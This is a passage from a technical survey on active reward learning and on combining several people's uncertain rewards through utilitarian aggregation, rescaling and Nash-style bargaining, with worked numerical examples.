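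Brown, Cui and Niekum developed ActiveVaR in 2018. They illustrate the need for it with a robot that sees someone place a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. The robot should ask for another demonstration with the objects arranged so that these goals lead to different placements. In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than random questions or the method of Lopes and colleagues.

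They also tested a question that may be easier for people to answer. The robot follows its current policy for eight steps from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad parts. An older method, ARC, which selects runs by how much the critique should reveal about the reward, learned more from each question. But ARC needed about 866 seconds per question, while ActiveVaR needed 0.01, so only ActiveVaR was fast enough for a robot working alongside a person.

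ActiveVaR has two weaknesses. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, the regret from a state may come from a bad choice much later on the route. Asking about that later state would then be more useful. VaR also doesn't reflect how large the regret is beyond the edge of the tail, so in the park, with α = 0.95, the learner would stop asking at once.

Bajgar and colleagues' own method, PAC-EIG, looks for a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It selects each question in four steps:

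1. In every state, provisionally pick the action that is most likely to be optimal.
2. For every posterior sample, compare this action with each alternative. Record whether it is at least as good, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by (1 − γ)ε or more.
3. For each possible starting state, simulate demonstrations and calculate how much information they would provide, on average, about these records.
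4. Request a demonstration from the starting state with the highest result.

The threshold in the second step is (1 − γ)ε because a loss of that size at every time step adds up to ε after discounting. PAC-EIG also avoids the problem of the second trip in the park. That trip can't change the decision, but PAC-EIG gives it a positive score because it would on average remove about a third of the uncertainty about whether crossing is a mistake.

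Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches its goal after a finite expected number of demonstrations. They describe this as the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes. As long as no policy meets the standard, some state must have at least a fixed probability of a serious mistake, and a demonstration there must provide at least a fixed amount of information. Dividing the initial uncertainty, which is finite, by this amount gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. The limit is far too high to use for planning. It is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for a grid of 100 cells with four actions, a beta of 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1.

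Far fewer demonstrations were enough in the experiments, where Bajgar and colleagues used simulated demonstrators and 16 random versions of each task. In the grid with the jail, PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 versions, as did Reward-EIG, a variant that targets information about the reward itself.

In a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting cells, a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the possible loss in each state by the policy's occupancy there performed best. By the 50th question, it had no regret under the true reward and met the standard for ε = δ = 0.1. Plain PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR performed worse than this version and about as well as each other, so the gain came from ignoring cells that the policy rarely visits. In an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, this advantage disappeared, and ActiveVaR roughly matched the newer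 methods.

Demonstrations of good behaviour can't reveal everything about a person's preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a program that buys her flights. The program correctly selects a nonstop flight for $7 in the training set. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and her choice of the $7 flight doesn't show how much she dislikes them. The learner therefore offers her two reward functions, one that would select an overnight flight for $6 and another that would select a daytime flight for $8. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth the extra $2 to her.

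The learner chooses such questions by how much information it expects them to give about the true reward. In this calculation, it subtracts the part of Alice's unpredictability that comes from her own mistakes, a correction missing from the method that got stuck in the jail. Mindermann and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 flights and 20 features, and in a navigation task, planning with the posterior mean and measuring regret in new environments. Asking about small, randomly chosen sets of reward functions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Questions selected for their information reduced regret further, and their advantage grew as random questions became less likely to address the remaining uncertainty. The answers again came from a program that followed the learner's model of the designer.

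All these methods use the posterior to identify what the learner doesn't know, so an overconfident posterior leads to poor questions as well as poor plans. Bajgar and colleagues showed this effect in 2026 experiments on random 8 × 8 grids, using Reward-EIG to select up to 30 starting states, each followed by a demonstration of at most five steps. The learner did nearly as well with QVIRL's approximate posterior as with ValueWalk's almost exact one. With AVRIL's, it did much worse and stopped improving after 10 questions.

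The likely reason is that AVRIL was overconfident, as it also was in the test with a hundred true rewards. In that test, AVRIL's ranges should have contained the true reward in 90 per cent of cells but did so in only 52 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for QVIRL and 89 per cent for ValueWalk.

Sampling methods such as ValueWalk are too slow for larger tasks, so the other test of QVIRL, on the spacecraft simulator Lunar Lander, compared it only with choosing queries at random. The learner started with one full demonstration and then chose among 100 starting states, and the expert controlled the spacecraft for ten steps from each chosen state. Over 10 runs, choosing states by Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR led to substantially higher returns than choosing them at random.

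## How should the uncertain rewards of several people be added up?

So far, the reward has belonged to one person. When a decision affects several people, each person's reward is uncertain, and the rewards may also differ. More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty about each person's reward but not the disagreement between people. Putting everyone's demonstrations into one posterior loses the distinction between uncertainty and disagreement.

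### What pooling does

Suppose two people walk through the park every morning. Crossing the grass is worth +2 to one of them and −4 to the other, the detour is worth −1 to both, and both have a beta of 1. The first walker crosses on 95 per cent of mornings and the second on 5 per cent, so a combined record of their trips contains about as many crossings as detours. Given ten of each, the posterior over the three values from the original example puts more than 99.999 per cent of its probability on 0, which is wrong for both walkers. A planner that uses this posterior sends both across the grass. The posterior has almost no spread, so this plan appears to carry no risk, yet the second walker does 3 points worse on every trip than by taking the detour.

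Developers of language models usually pool this way when they train a reward model on many people's answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who gave them. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of options, the standard fit ranks the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options.

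Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and can mention a grant for poorer families. Suppose 80 per cent of the students are well off and lose 1 point each by reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per student on average. But 80 per cent of the answers favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give a higher score to responses that leave it out.

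Pooling ranks options by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. It doesn't do so in general, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. They also show that Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with its percentile among all the options and averages the percentiles. Anyone who pools comparisons has therefore chosen a way to put different people's utilities on one scale.

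Their own method learns a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. The spread reflects hidden context rather than a lack of data, so it needn't shrink as more answers come in. In the 2023 experiments, raters judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. When the model learned from the helpfulness comparisons alone, differences between the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores. The figure was 77 per cent with the harmlessness comparisons alone, but only 53 per cent with both.

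Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. One version of their method, which scored each reply by the first percentile of its distribution, made this mistake for 13 per cent and was almost as accurate in judging helpfulness.

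That rule resembles the risk-averse planning of earlier sections, but here low scores can reflect disagreement among raters rather than the planner's uncertainty. If the low scores come from 2 per cent of the raters, using the first percentile gives those raters a veto, even when the planner knows exactly what everyone wants. A veto may be right for harmful replies, where the hidden context was the question the raters had to answer. If the raters had different tastes instead, the veto would need a separate justification.

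### Harsanyi's theorem

If the planner keeps a separate posterior for each person, it needs a rule for combining them. The classic argument for adding comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that every person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and that the planner does too. Suppose also that the planner respects unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the planner strictly prefers it. The planner's utility must then have the form

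v_0 = Σ_i w_i v_i + c

where v_i is the utility of person i, every weight w_i is positive, and c is a constant. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add the condition that makes the weights unique: for each person, there must be two lotteries that differ in value for that person and for nobody else.

Unanimity makes the planner indifferent between two lotteries that give everyone the same utilities, so the planner's utility can depend only on the list v_1, …, v_n. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the midpoint of their two utilities, and it must give the planner the midpoint too. The same holds for every other mixture, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this.

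The theorem implies that if two people want a prize equally and have equal weights, the planner is indifferent between giving it to one of them and tossing a coin for it. Some people reject this because they think the coin toss is fairer, but they then have to give up the assumption that the planner maximises expected utility.

According to Mongin (1994), Harsanyi repeatedly used the theorem to justify utilitarianism. Amartya Sen disputed this in 1976, and Weymark later made the objection precise. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between lotteries, and they need not measure how well off people are. Someone whose well-being in three outcomes is 0, 1 and 2 might like risk and choose between lotteries as if the values were 0, 1 and 4. Adding such numbers across people doesn't give their total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend a utilitarian reading, but they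 have to assume that one can extend a utilitarian ranking of riskless options to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's conditions.

Inferred rewards have the form the theorem requires, because a demonstrator who maximises expected return ranks lotteries by expected return. They are also open to Sen's objection, since they too come from choices. A planner must still choose the weights, which the theorem doesn't determine, and account for uncertainty about people's utilities, which the theorem assumes are known.

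### If everyone's rewards share a unit

Suppose for now that all the rewards are in the same unit and all the weights are equal. The mean-reward theorem then lets a planner that maximises expected total return add up everyone's posterior mean rewards and plan with the sum. This holds even if different people's rewards are statistically dependent under the posterior.

A planner that is risk-averse about the total needs information about such connections. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to each of two people, with equal probability.

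| The two people's rewards | Possible totals | Expected total | CVaR over the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | −20 (25%), 0 (50%), +20 (25%) | 0 | −10 |
| Always the same | −20 (50%), +20 (50%) | 0 | −20 |

Doubts about different people's rewards are likely to be connected when they have a common source. If the planner doesn't know whether the lawn is newly seeded, for instance, crossing may turn out badly for everyone at once. To capture this, the planner needs joint samples, each containing one reward function for every person. The weighted sum of the reward functions in a joint sample is a reward function too, so BROIL can plan with these sums as it would with one person's samples. If the planner runs a separate sampler for each person and pairs the results at random, it treats the doubts as independent. In the last row of the table, it would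 then underestimate the risk by half.

Limiting risk in the total reward doesn't protect individuals. An action that is certain to give one person +20 and another −10 has a certain total of +10, so it has no risk by this measure. To protect each person, a planner has to apply CVaR, or a minimum return, to each person separately.

### Behaviour doesn't supply the unit

The zero point of each person's rewards doesn't affect which total is highest, but the unit does, because multiplying one person's rewards by ten gives that person ten times the weight. Behaviour depends only on beta times the reward, so a walker with a beta of 1 who gains 3 points by crossing and a walker with a beta of 3 who gains 1 point both cross 95 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone the same beta assumes that people who make mistakes equally often have the same amount at stake.

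One could defend that assumption by taking as each person's unit the smallest improvement that the person notices with a given probability. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* argues that choices contain more information than standard economic models use, because people notice an improvement only if it is large enough. In the Boltzmann model, a person picks the better of two options 75 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by about 1.1/beta, so using this difference as the unit amounts to giving everyone the same beta. The drawback is that a careful person, who notices small differences, would count for more than a tired or hurried one with the same interests.

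The usual alternative is to divide each person's rewards by a statistic of those rewards, such as the range (the difference between the person's best and worst options) or the standard deviation over all the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalising the variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another method, based on the difference between the best option and the mean.

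These methods can lead to different choices. Suppose there are ten options. Ann likes one, and Ben likes five of the others. Each values the options they like at 1 and the rest at 0.

| Each person's rewards divided by | Value of Ann's option to her | Value of Ben's options to him | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Standard deviation | 3.33 | 2 | Ann's option |
| Best minus mean | 1.11 | 2 | One of Ben's options |

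The range is also the easiest to compute for policies. For each reward function, the planner solves two ordinary planning problems, one to find the best policy and one to find the worst. A mean or a variance would require a distribution over policies, and it isn't obvious which distribution to use.

### Rescale first or average first?

When rewards are uncertain, the planner must also choose whether to rescale each posterior sample before averaging or to average first and rescale the mean. Suppose Person 1's rewards for options a, b and c are known, but Person 2's could be either of two equally likely sets.

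| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2, mild candidate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person 2, strong candidate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, rescaling first | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Total, averaging first | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0 |

If we rescale first, the strong candidate becomes (1, 0, 0), Person 2's average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), and b has the highest total. If we average first, Person 2's average is (5, 0.5, 0.25), which becomes (1, 0.05, 0) on a scale from 0 to 1, and a has the highest total.

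The argument for rescaling first is that a planner that knew Person 2's true rewards would rescale them and add them to Person 1's. Option a would then score 0.2 under the mild candidate and 1.2 under the strong one, and option b would score 2 and 1. Rescaling first picks the option with the highest average score. Averaging first picks an option whose average score is 0.8 points lower.

Averaging first can even pick an option that the planner would reject whichever candidate turned out to be true. This example has four options, and all the rewards already run from 0 to 1:

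| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2, if fond of c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2, if fond of d | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Option b beats a by 1.4 to 1.1 under both candidates, and it also beats c and d. If the planner averages before rescaling, however, Person 2's mean rewards of (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) become (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and a beats b by 1.5 to 1. The planner doesn't know whether Person 2 likes c or d, so Person 2's strong preferences about them cancel out in the mean. Rescaling then stretches the mild preference for a over b to fill the whole scale. Person 2 gains influence over the choice between a and b only because the planner knows little about Person 2's other preferences.

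Rescaling first, however, ignores how much is at stake under each candidate. In the example with three options, suppose a well-founded beta puts both of Person 2's candidates in the same unit. Option a is then worth 10 to Person 2 under the strong candidate, and b is worth only 1 under the mild one. If only Person 2 were affected, the planner should choose a, which has a mean of 5 against 0.5 for b. Rescaling first makes the two options tie. If the mild candidate had a probability of 55 per cent, rescaling first would choose b, even though a would have a mean of 4.5 against 0.55. In a group, rescaling first can reject the option that has the highest expected reward for every member. Averaging first never does this, because rescaling a person's mean rewards doesn't change their order.

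The planner can avoid both faults by dividing all of a person's candidates by a single number, such as the average of their ranges, and keeping that number when new evidence arrives. Person 2's ranges are 1 and 10, so the number is 5.5, and option a narrowly wins by 1.11 to 1.09. In the example with four options, every range is 1, and the planner chooses b. But if the mild candidate turns out to be true, the difference between Person 2's best and worst options counts for only 0.18, compared with 1 for Person 1.

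The right order therefore depends on the purpose of rescaling. If rescaling is meant to give everyone an equal say, the planner should rescale every sample, since Person 2 is entitled to a full say whichever candidate is true. The planner should also rescale every sample if the samples have no common unit, because the 10 is then meaningless. If the samples do share a unit and the planner only needs an exchange rate between people, scaling each person's rewards by one fixed number is better. Averaging first takes the least computation, since it needs only the posterior means, but it has the weakest justification.

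### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with equal weights. Arrow proved in his 1951 impossibility theorem that no reasonable way of combining rankings meets a short list of conditions. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of those conditions.

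The condition they weaken most is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of why this is too strict. One person values three options at 1, 0 and x, and another values them at 0, 1 and x. It seems reasonable for the group to like the third option best when x is close to 1 and least when x is close to 0. Arrow's condition forbids this change because neither person's ranking changes. The weaker condition allows it, because it lets the planner ignore an option only if everyone finds that option exactly as good as another that remains available.

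Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's theorem. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. In the example above, Person 1 values a at 0.2 because Person 1 is indifferent between a and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of b, the best option, and an 80 per cent chance of c, the worst. If two people have opposite preferences between two lotteries, equally strong by this measure, and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires the planner to be indifferent too. Harsanyi's weights must then be equal, because otherwise the planner would side with the person who has the larger weight. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the rule from three axioms about how the planner trades one person's chance of their best option against another's.

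None of these results shows that the difference between best and worst is equally important to everyone. Karni and Weymark call that assumption a normative judgment, which treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being even if they don't.

In the college chatbot example, this judgment can change which reply wins. If the only options are to mention the grant or leave it out, every student has a range of 1, and relative utilitarianism reduces to a majority vote. Mentioning the grant loses by 80 to 20, as it did with pooled comparisons. A third option could be a useless reply that the well-off students find 20 points worse than leaving the grant out, and that the poorer students find just as bad as leaving it out. With that option included, the well-off students lose only a twentieth of their range by reading about the grant, and mentioning it wins by an average of 0.96 to 0.8.

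This result is better, but it depends on an option that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reports that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because such options can change the outcome. The paper derives a different scale from six axioms. This scale measures each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries that can't be improved for one person without making someone else worse off. The useless reply is not on the frontier, so it has no effect, and the grant loses again. To account for how much the grant matters to the poorer students, a planner needs evidence from outside this decision about the sizes of gains and losses.

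Range rescaling also gives demonstrators a reason to misrepresent their preferences. They can gain by pretending to dislike the compromise, though not by exaggerating all their rewards in proportion, because the rescaling removes the exaggeration. If Person 1 behaved as if option a were worth 0 instead of 0.2, averaging first would give a total of 1 for a and 1.05 for b, and Person 1 would get b. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people who rate a language model's answers similar incentives.

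All these rules assume that people agree about probabilities. When they don't, a unanimous preference may not deserve respect. For example, two neighbours may both want the park gate left open, one because she likes company and is sure walkers will come, and the other because he likes quiet and is sure they won't. At least one of them is mistaken. Brandl therefore applies unanimity only where such differences in belief don't matter, and arrives at a rule that averages people's beliefs and adds their rescaled utilities. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves for a broad class of preferences that a planner who respects every unanimous preference must ignore someone, unless there is a probability distribution everyone considers most plausible. Without such a distribution, this is true however slightly people's beliefs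 differ. It is therefore safer to take only the rewards from people and combine them with one shared set of probabilities.

### A set of utility functions for the group

A planner that doesn't trust its probabilities can keep a set of plausible utility functions for each person and derive a set for the group. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study people who are unsure of their own tastes. Such a person considers one lottery at least as good as another only if all their utility functions agree, and reserves judgment if the functions disagree.

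Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) had applied the usual unanimity condition to such people. It implies that every utility function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each person. But the group's set may leave out most of the possible combinations, so a planner could discard a utility function that every member considers plausible. For cases where some people reserve judgment, Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group mustn't either. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every combination of the members' utility functions has a weighted sum in the group's set. Their proof requires a pair of outcomes that everybody ranks the same way under all their utility functions. If all members have the same set, the two conditions together imply that the group has that set too.

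In the example with options a, b and c, the group's set would contain two sums, each adding Person 1's rewards to one of Person 2's candidates. With both candidates rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sums are (0.2, 2, 0.5) and (1.2, 1, 0). Option b scores higher than c in both, so the group prefers b to c. It reserves judgment between a and b, and between a and c. To act, the planner needs a further rule, such as maximin, which picks b because its lowest total, 1, is the highest of the three.

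With 1,000 reward samples for each of five people, there are 10^15 combinations of samples. If the weights are fixed, a maximin planner doesn't have to list them, because a policy's lowest total return is the sum of each person's lowest return.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which may differ from one combination to the next, so it doesn't solve the problem of units. Like maximin, it also doesn't use probabilities, so someone who starts from a posterior must decide which reward functions are improbable enough to leave out. The interpretation also differs, because Person 2 may know which option is best. In that case, only the planner is uncertain, and it should ask Person 2 before reserving judgment on Person 2's behalf.

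### Learning several people's rewards together

Demonstrations by people who affect one another raise another problem, because someone may act out of concern for the others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by writing the reward that person i pursues as

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (average of the other people's r_k)

where r_i is the person's own, or intrinsic, reward and λ_i is the person's altruism. It is 0 for someone who is purely selfish and negative for someone who wants to harm the others.

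The distinction between intrinsic rewards and the rewards people pursue matters for any rule that adds rewards. Suppose an action's intrinsic reward is 3 for Ann and −2 for Ben, which totals 1. If Ann cares about Ben as much as about herself, the rewards they pursue are 3 − 2 = 1 for Ann and −2 for Ben, which total −1. A planner that added these would reject the action because it had counted Ben's loss twice. If Ann disliked Ben, adding the rewards they pursue would count part of his loss as a benefit. Adding intrinsic rewards avoids both problems, although some people may want their concern for others to count.

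When the same people always act together, altruism is hard to separate from intrinsic reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the observer sees each person in two sufficiently different groups, the altruism levels can be identified exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. They assume that everyone knows everyone else's intrinsic rewards and acts Boltzmann-rationally given how the others behave.

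The posterior over reward functions can be computed in two ways. The first extends the usual Boltzmann likelihood to several people, which requires solving for everyone's behaviour together. The second infers a posterior over people's policies, then gives more weight to reward functions under which each person's policy is close to a Boltzmann-rational response to the others' policies. The second method needs less computation because it only has to evaluate the current policies.

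The main test used random three-player games with 512 states, in which four simulated agents took turns playing. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method that needs less computation had an error of 0.024 for altruism, compared with 0.040 for the method based on the usual likelihood. The first method's error rose to 0.352 when it was given demonstrations from only one group of three, with the same total number of demonstrations. Two existing methods that don't combine groups had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

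A second test took place in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked on each shift. After 1,000 demonstrations, an AI partner replaced one chef and maximised that chef's inferred intrinsic reward plus a chosen multiple of the remaining chef's. When the method had seen all three pairs of chefs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. With an existing method that had seen only one pair, increasing the multiple did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse.

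The joint posterior from this kind of inference could supply the joint samples that a risk-averse planner needs, with each person's altruism separated out. It would not establish a common unit for their rewards, since Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that all agents have the same beta and that every intrinsic reward lies between 0 and 1.

The kitchen test covers much of the process of getting from demonstrations to a decision for a group. However, the experimenters chose how much weight the other chef received, and the AI partner planned with one inferred reward function per chef, so the remaining uncertainty played no part in its decisions. A test of the whole process would use joint samples to choose the policy, and compare the different orders of rescaling and averaging on people whose true rewards are known to the experimenters but not to the planner. The simulated chefs would suit this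 test if their rewards had different units.

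## How can people bargain when their rewards are only estimated?

Adding up several people's rewards requires a common unit, which their behaviour doesn't supply. Bargaining theory avoids this problem by comparing each person's return with what they would get without a deal. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the classic rule, assuming that each party knows the other's preferences exactly. A planner that has only a posterior over each person's rewards must decide how to apply the rule, and the obvious ways of doing so can select different deals.

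### Gains over no deal

A bargaining problem has two parts. One is the set of possible deals, each represented by a list of returns v_1, …, v_n, one for each person. The other is the disagreement point, a list d_1, …, d_n of what each person gets if no bargain is struck. A deal needs everyone's consent, whereas any one person can bring about the disagreement point by refusing, as Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out. Among the deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal, Nash's solution is the one with the highest product of gains:

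(v_1 − d_1) × (v_2 − d_2) × … × (v_n − d_n)

Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns five small items, and Jack, who owns four. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a product of only 56. The two scales are arbitrary, so we may multiply all of Jack's values by 10. A planner that maximised the sum would then give Jack everything except possibly the pen, and leave Bill worse off than with no deal. The deal with the highest product would stay the same, because every product would grow tenfold.

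Nash proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. In the terms that Kıbrıs uses, they are:

- Pareto optimality: no other deal is better for one person without being worse for another.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of one person's utility doesn't change the deal.
- Contraction independence: removing deals that the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice.

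To prove this, we can choose the zeros and units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the deal with the highest product is (1, 1). No available deal has gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a deal with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. All the deals therefore lie inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains add up to at most 2. The solution for the larger set must be (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto optimality, so it must also be (1, 1) for the original set by contraction independence.

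This argument requires that the parties can mix deals, which randomised policies allow. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so a planner can find the Nash solution by maximising Σ log(v_i − d_i) over the occupancies. This function is concave, so a search that keeps improving the policy can't get stuck at a poor one.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's axiom of contraction independence with individual monotonicity, under which new deals can't harm a person if they leave the other's best possible gain unchanged. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two people can choose between gains of (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or any mixture. Nash's rule selects (75, 75). If a deal with gains of (100, 70) is added, Nash's rule selects it instead, and the second person loses 5 points even though the first person's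 best possible gain is still 100.

Their solution gives everyone the same fraction of their best possible gain,

(v_i − d_i) / (a_i − d_i)

where a_i is the highest return that person i could get from any deal that leaves nobody worse off than no deal. In the example, it moves from (75, 75) to about (77, 77). Kıbrıs compares the two solutions in a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union gains 1 − t and the candidate √t. Nash's solution is a tariff of 0.33, with gains of 0.67 and 0.58, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is 0.38, with a gain of 0.62 for each.

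Both solutions satisfy scale invariance, the axiom that matters most for inferred rewards. But scale invariance only covers changing the unit of all of a person's utilities at once. A posterior contains many candidate reward functions for each person, and each may have its own unit.

### Three ways to use the posterior

Let G_i be the gain of person i under a reward function drawn from the posterior. A planner could choose the policy that maximises any of these:

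1. The product of the mean gains, E[G_1] × E[G_2].
2. The expected product of the gains, E[G_1 × G_2].
3. The expected sum of the log gains, E[log G_1 + log G_2].

When rewards are known, all three select the Nash solution. An example shows how they differ when rewards are uncertain. Two neighbours share a gardening robot that stays in its shed unless they agree on a plan. Person 1 gains 4 from either plan x or plan y. Person 2 has one of two equally likely reward functions. Person 2 gains 9 from plan x under the first and 1 under the second, and gains 4 from plan y under both.

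| | Person 2's gains | Product of means | Expected product | Expected sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan x | 9 or 1 | 20 | 20 | 2.48 |
| Plan y | 4 or 4 | 16 | 16 | 2.77 |
| Plan x, second reward multiplied by 10 | 9 or 10 | 38 | 38 | 3.64 |
| Plan y, second reward multiplied by 10 | 4 or 40 | 88 | 88 | 3.92 |

The first two procedures choose x and the third chooses y. The logarithm favours y because it grows more slowly as gains increase, so raising a gain from 4 to 9 adds less to the logarithm than lowering it from 4 to 1 takes away.

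The first two procedures agree here because Person 1's gain is certain. For any fixed policy,

E[G_1 × G_2] = E[G_1] × E[G_2] + Cov(G_1, G_2)

The covariance is zero whenever the posteriors for the two people are independent. It is positive if the planner's errors about them tend to go in the same direction, for instance because it doesn't know whether a lawn they both use is newly seeded. Suppose there are two equally likely joint samples, and plan a gives both people a gain of 1 under the first and 5 under the second, while plan b gives both 3.5 for certain. Plan b has the higher product of means, 12.25 to 9. Plan a has the higher expected product, 13 to 12.25, although its mean gain is lower for both people. The expected product seems the weakest of the three, because it is hard to see why two people should accept less on average so that their gains rise and fall together.

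The other two procedures take a separate average for each person, so they don't depend on how the errors in different people's estimated rewards are related. A planner can therefore run a separate sampler for each person. The first of these two procedures needs only the posterior mean rewards.

In all three, a gain is a difference between expected returns, so it already averages over any coin toss by the planner. If the planner tosses a coin between gains of (8, 0) and (0, 8), the expected gains are (4, 4) and their product is 16, even though the product after the toss is always 0. Nash also averages over the toss, and remarks that a fair bargain may leave it to chance who gains.

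### Changing the unit of one sample

In the last two rows of the table, Person 2's second reward function is multiplied by 10. This changes the choice from x to y under both procedures based on products, while y's margin over x under the logs stays the same.

The reason is that log(c × G) = log c + log G. If sample k has probability p_k and we multiply its reward by c_k, the expected log gain of every policy changes by the same amount, Σ p_k log c_k. In the table that amount is half of log 10, or 1.15, for both plans. Adding a constant to a sample's reward has no effect either, because it adds the same number to the return of every policy, including the parties' fallback, and that number cancels when we subtract d_i. The only increasing functions with this property are the logarithm and versions of it multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant.

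The best policy under the log rule also maximises a weighted sum of all the sampled rewards. In this sum, person i's reward under sample k has the weight p_k / G_ik, where G_ik is the person's gain from the best policy under that sample. Multiplying a reward by 10 also multiplies the gain by 10, so the weight falls to a tenth and the sum stays the same.

If the robot may alternate between the plans, the log rule has it follow x 27 per cent of the time. Person 2 then gains 5.33 under the first reward function and 3.2 under the second. The change of unit doesn't affect this share, but it switches the product-of-means rule from always choosing x to always choosing y.

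Unlike the worst-case rules described earlier, the log rule is protected against changes of unit. This makes it attractive when the demonstrator's beta is unknown or the demonstrator hardly ever makes a mistake, because the sampled rewards then have no common scale.

If the samples do share a unit, however, the log rule discards useful information. Person 1 is indifferent between plans x and y, while Person 2 has a mean gain of 5 from x and 4 from y. Someone who was unsure of their own tastes and wanted the highest expected reward would reasonably choose x, but the log rule chooses y. When a well-founded beta fixes the scale, the product of mean gains is easier to defend than the log rule.

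### One sample can block a deal

The logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, and a loss has no logarithm. A planner that uses the log rule must therefore reject any policy if, in even one posterior sample, someone does not gain from it.

The product of means has the opposite fault. Suppose a third plan gives Person 2 a gain of 10 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. Person 2's mean gain is 4.5, so the product of the two people's mean gains is 18 and the planner prefers this plan to y. Yet the posterior probability that Person 2 would be worse off than with no deal is one half. If Person 2 knows which reward function is true, there is an even chance they will refuse, and imposing the plan anyway would not be a bargain.

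The veto makes the log rule depend on how many samples the planner draws. If one person's gain from a plan has a Gaussian posterior with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one sample shows a loss is 13 per cent with 100 independent samples and 74 per cent with 1,000. The veto is also abrupt. Lowering the gain in one of a thousand samples from 1 to a millionth reduces the expected log by only 0.014, but lowering it to exactly zero rules the plan out.

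A planner can check in advance whether any policy avoids the veto by solving the linear programme for worst-case planning with the constraint B ≤ v_ik − d_ik for every person i and sample k. If the highest possible B is zero or less, the log rule leaves only the disagreement point.

A middle way is to require a minimum probability of gain for each person:

P(G_i > 0) ≥ α

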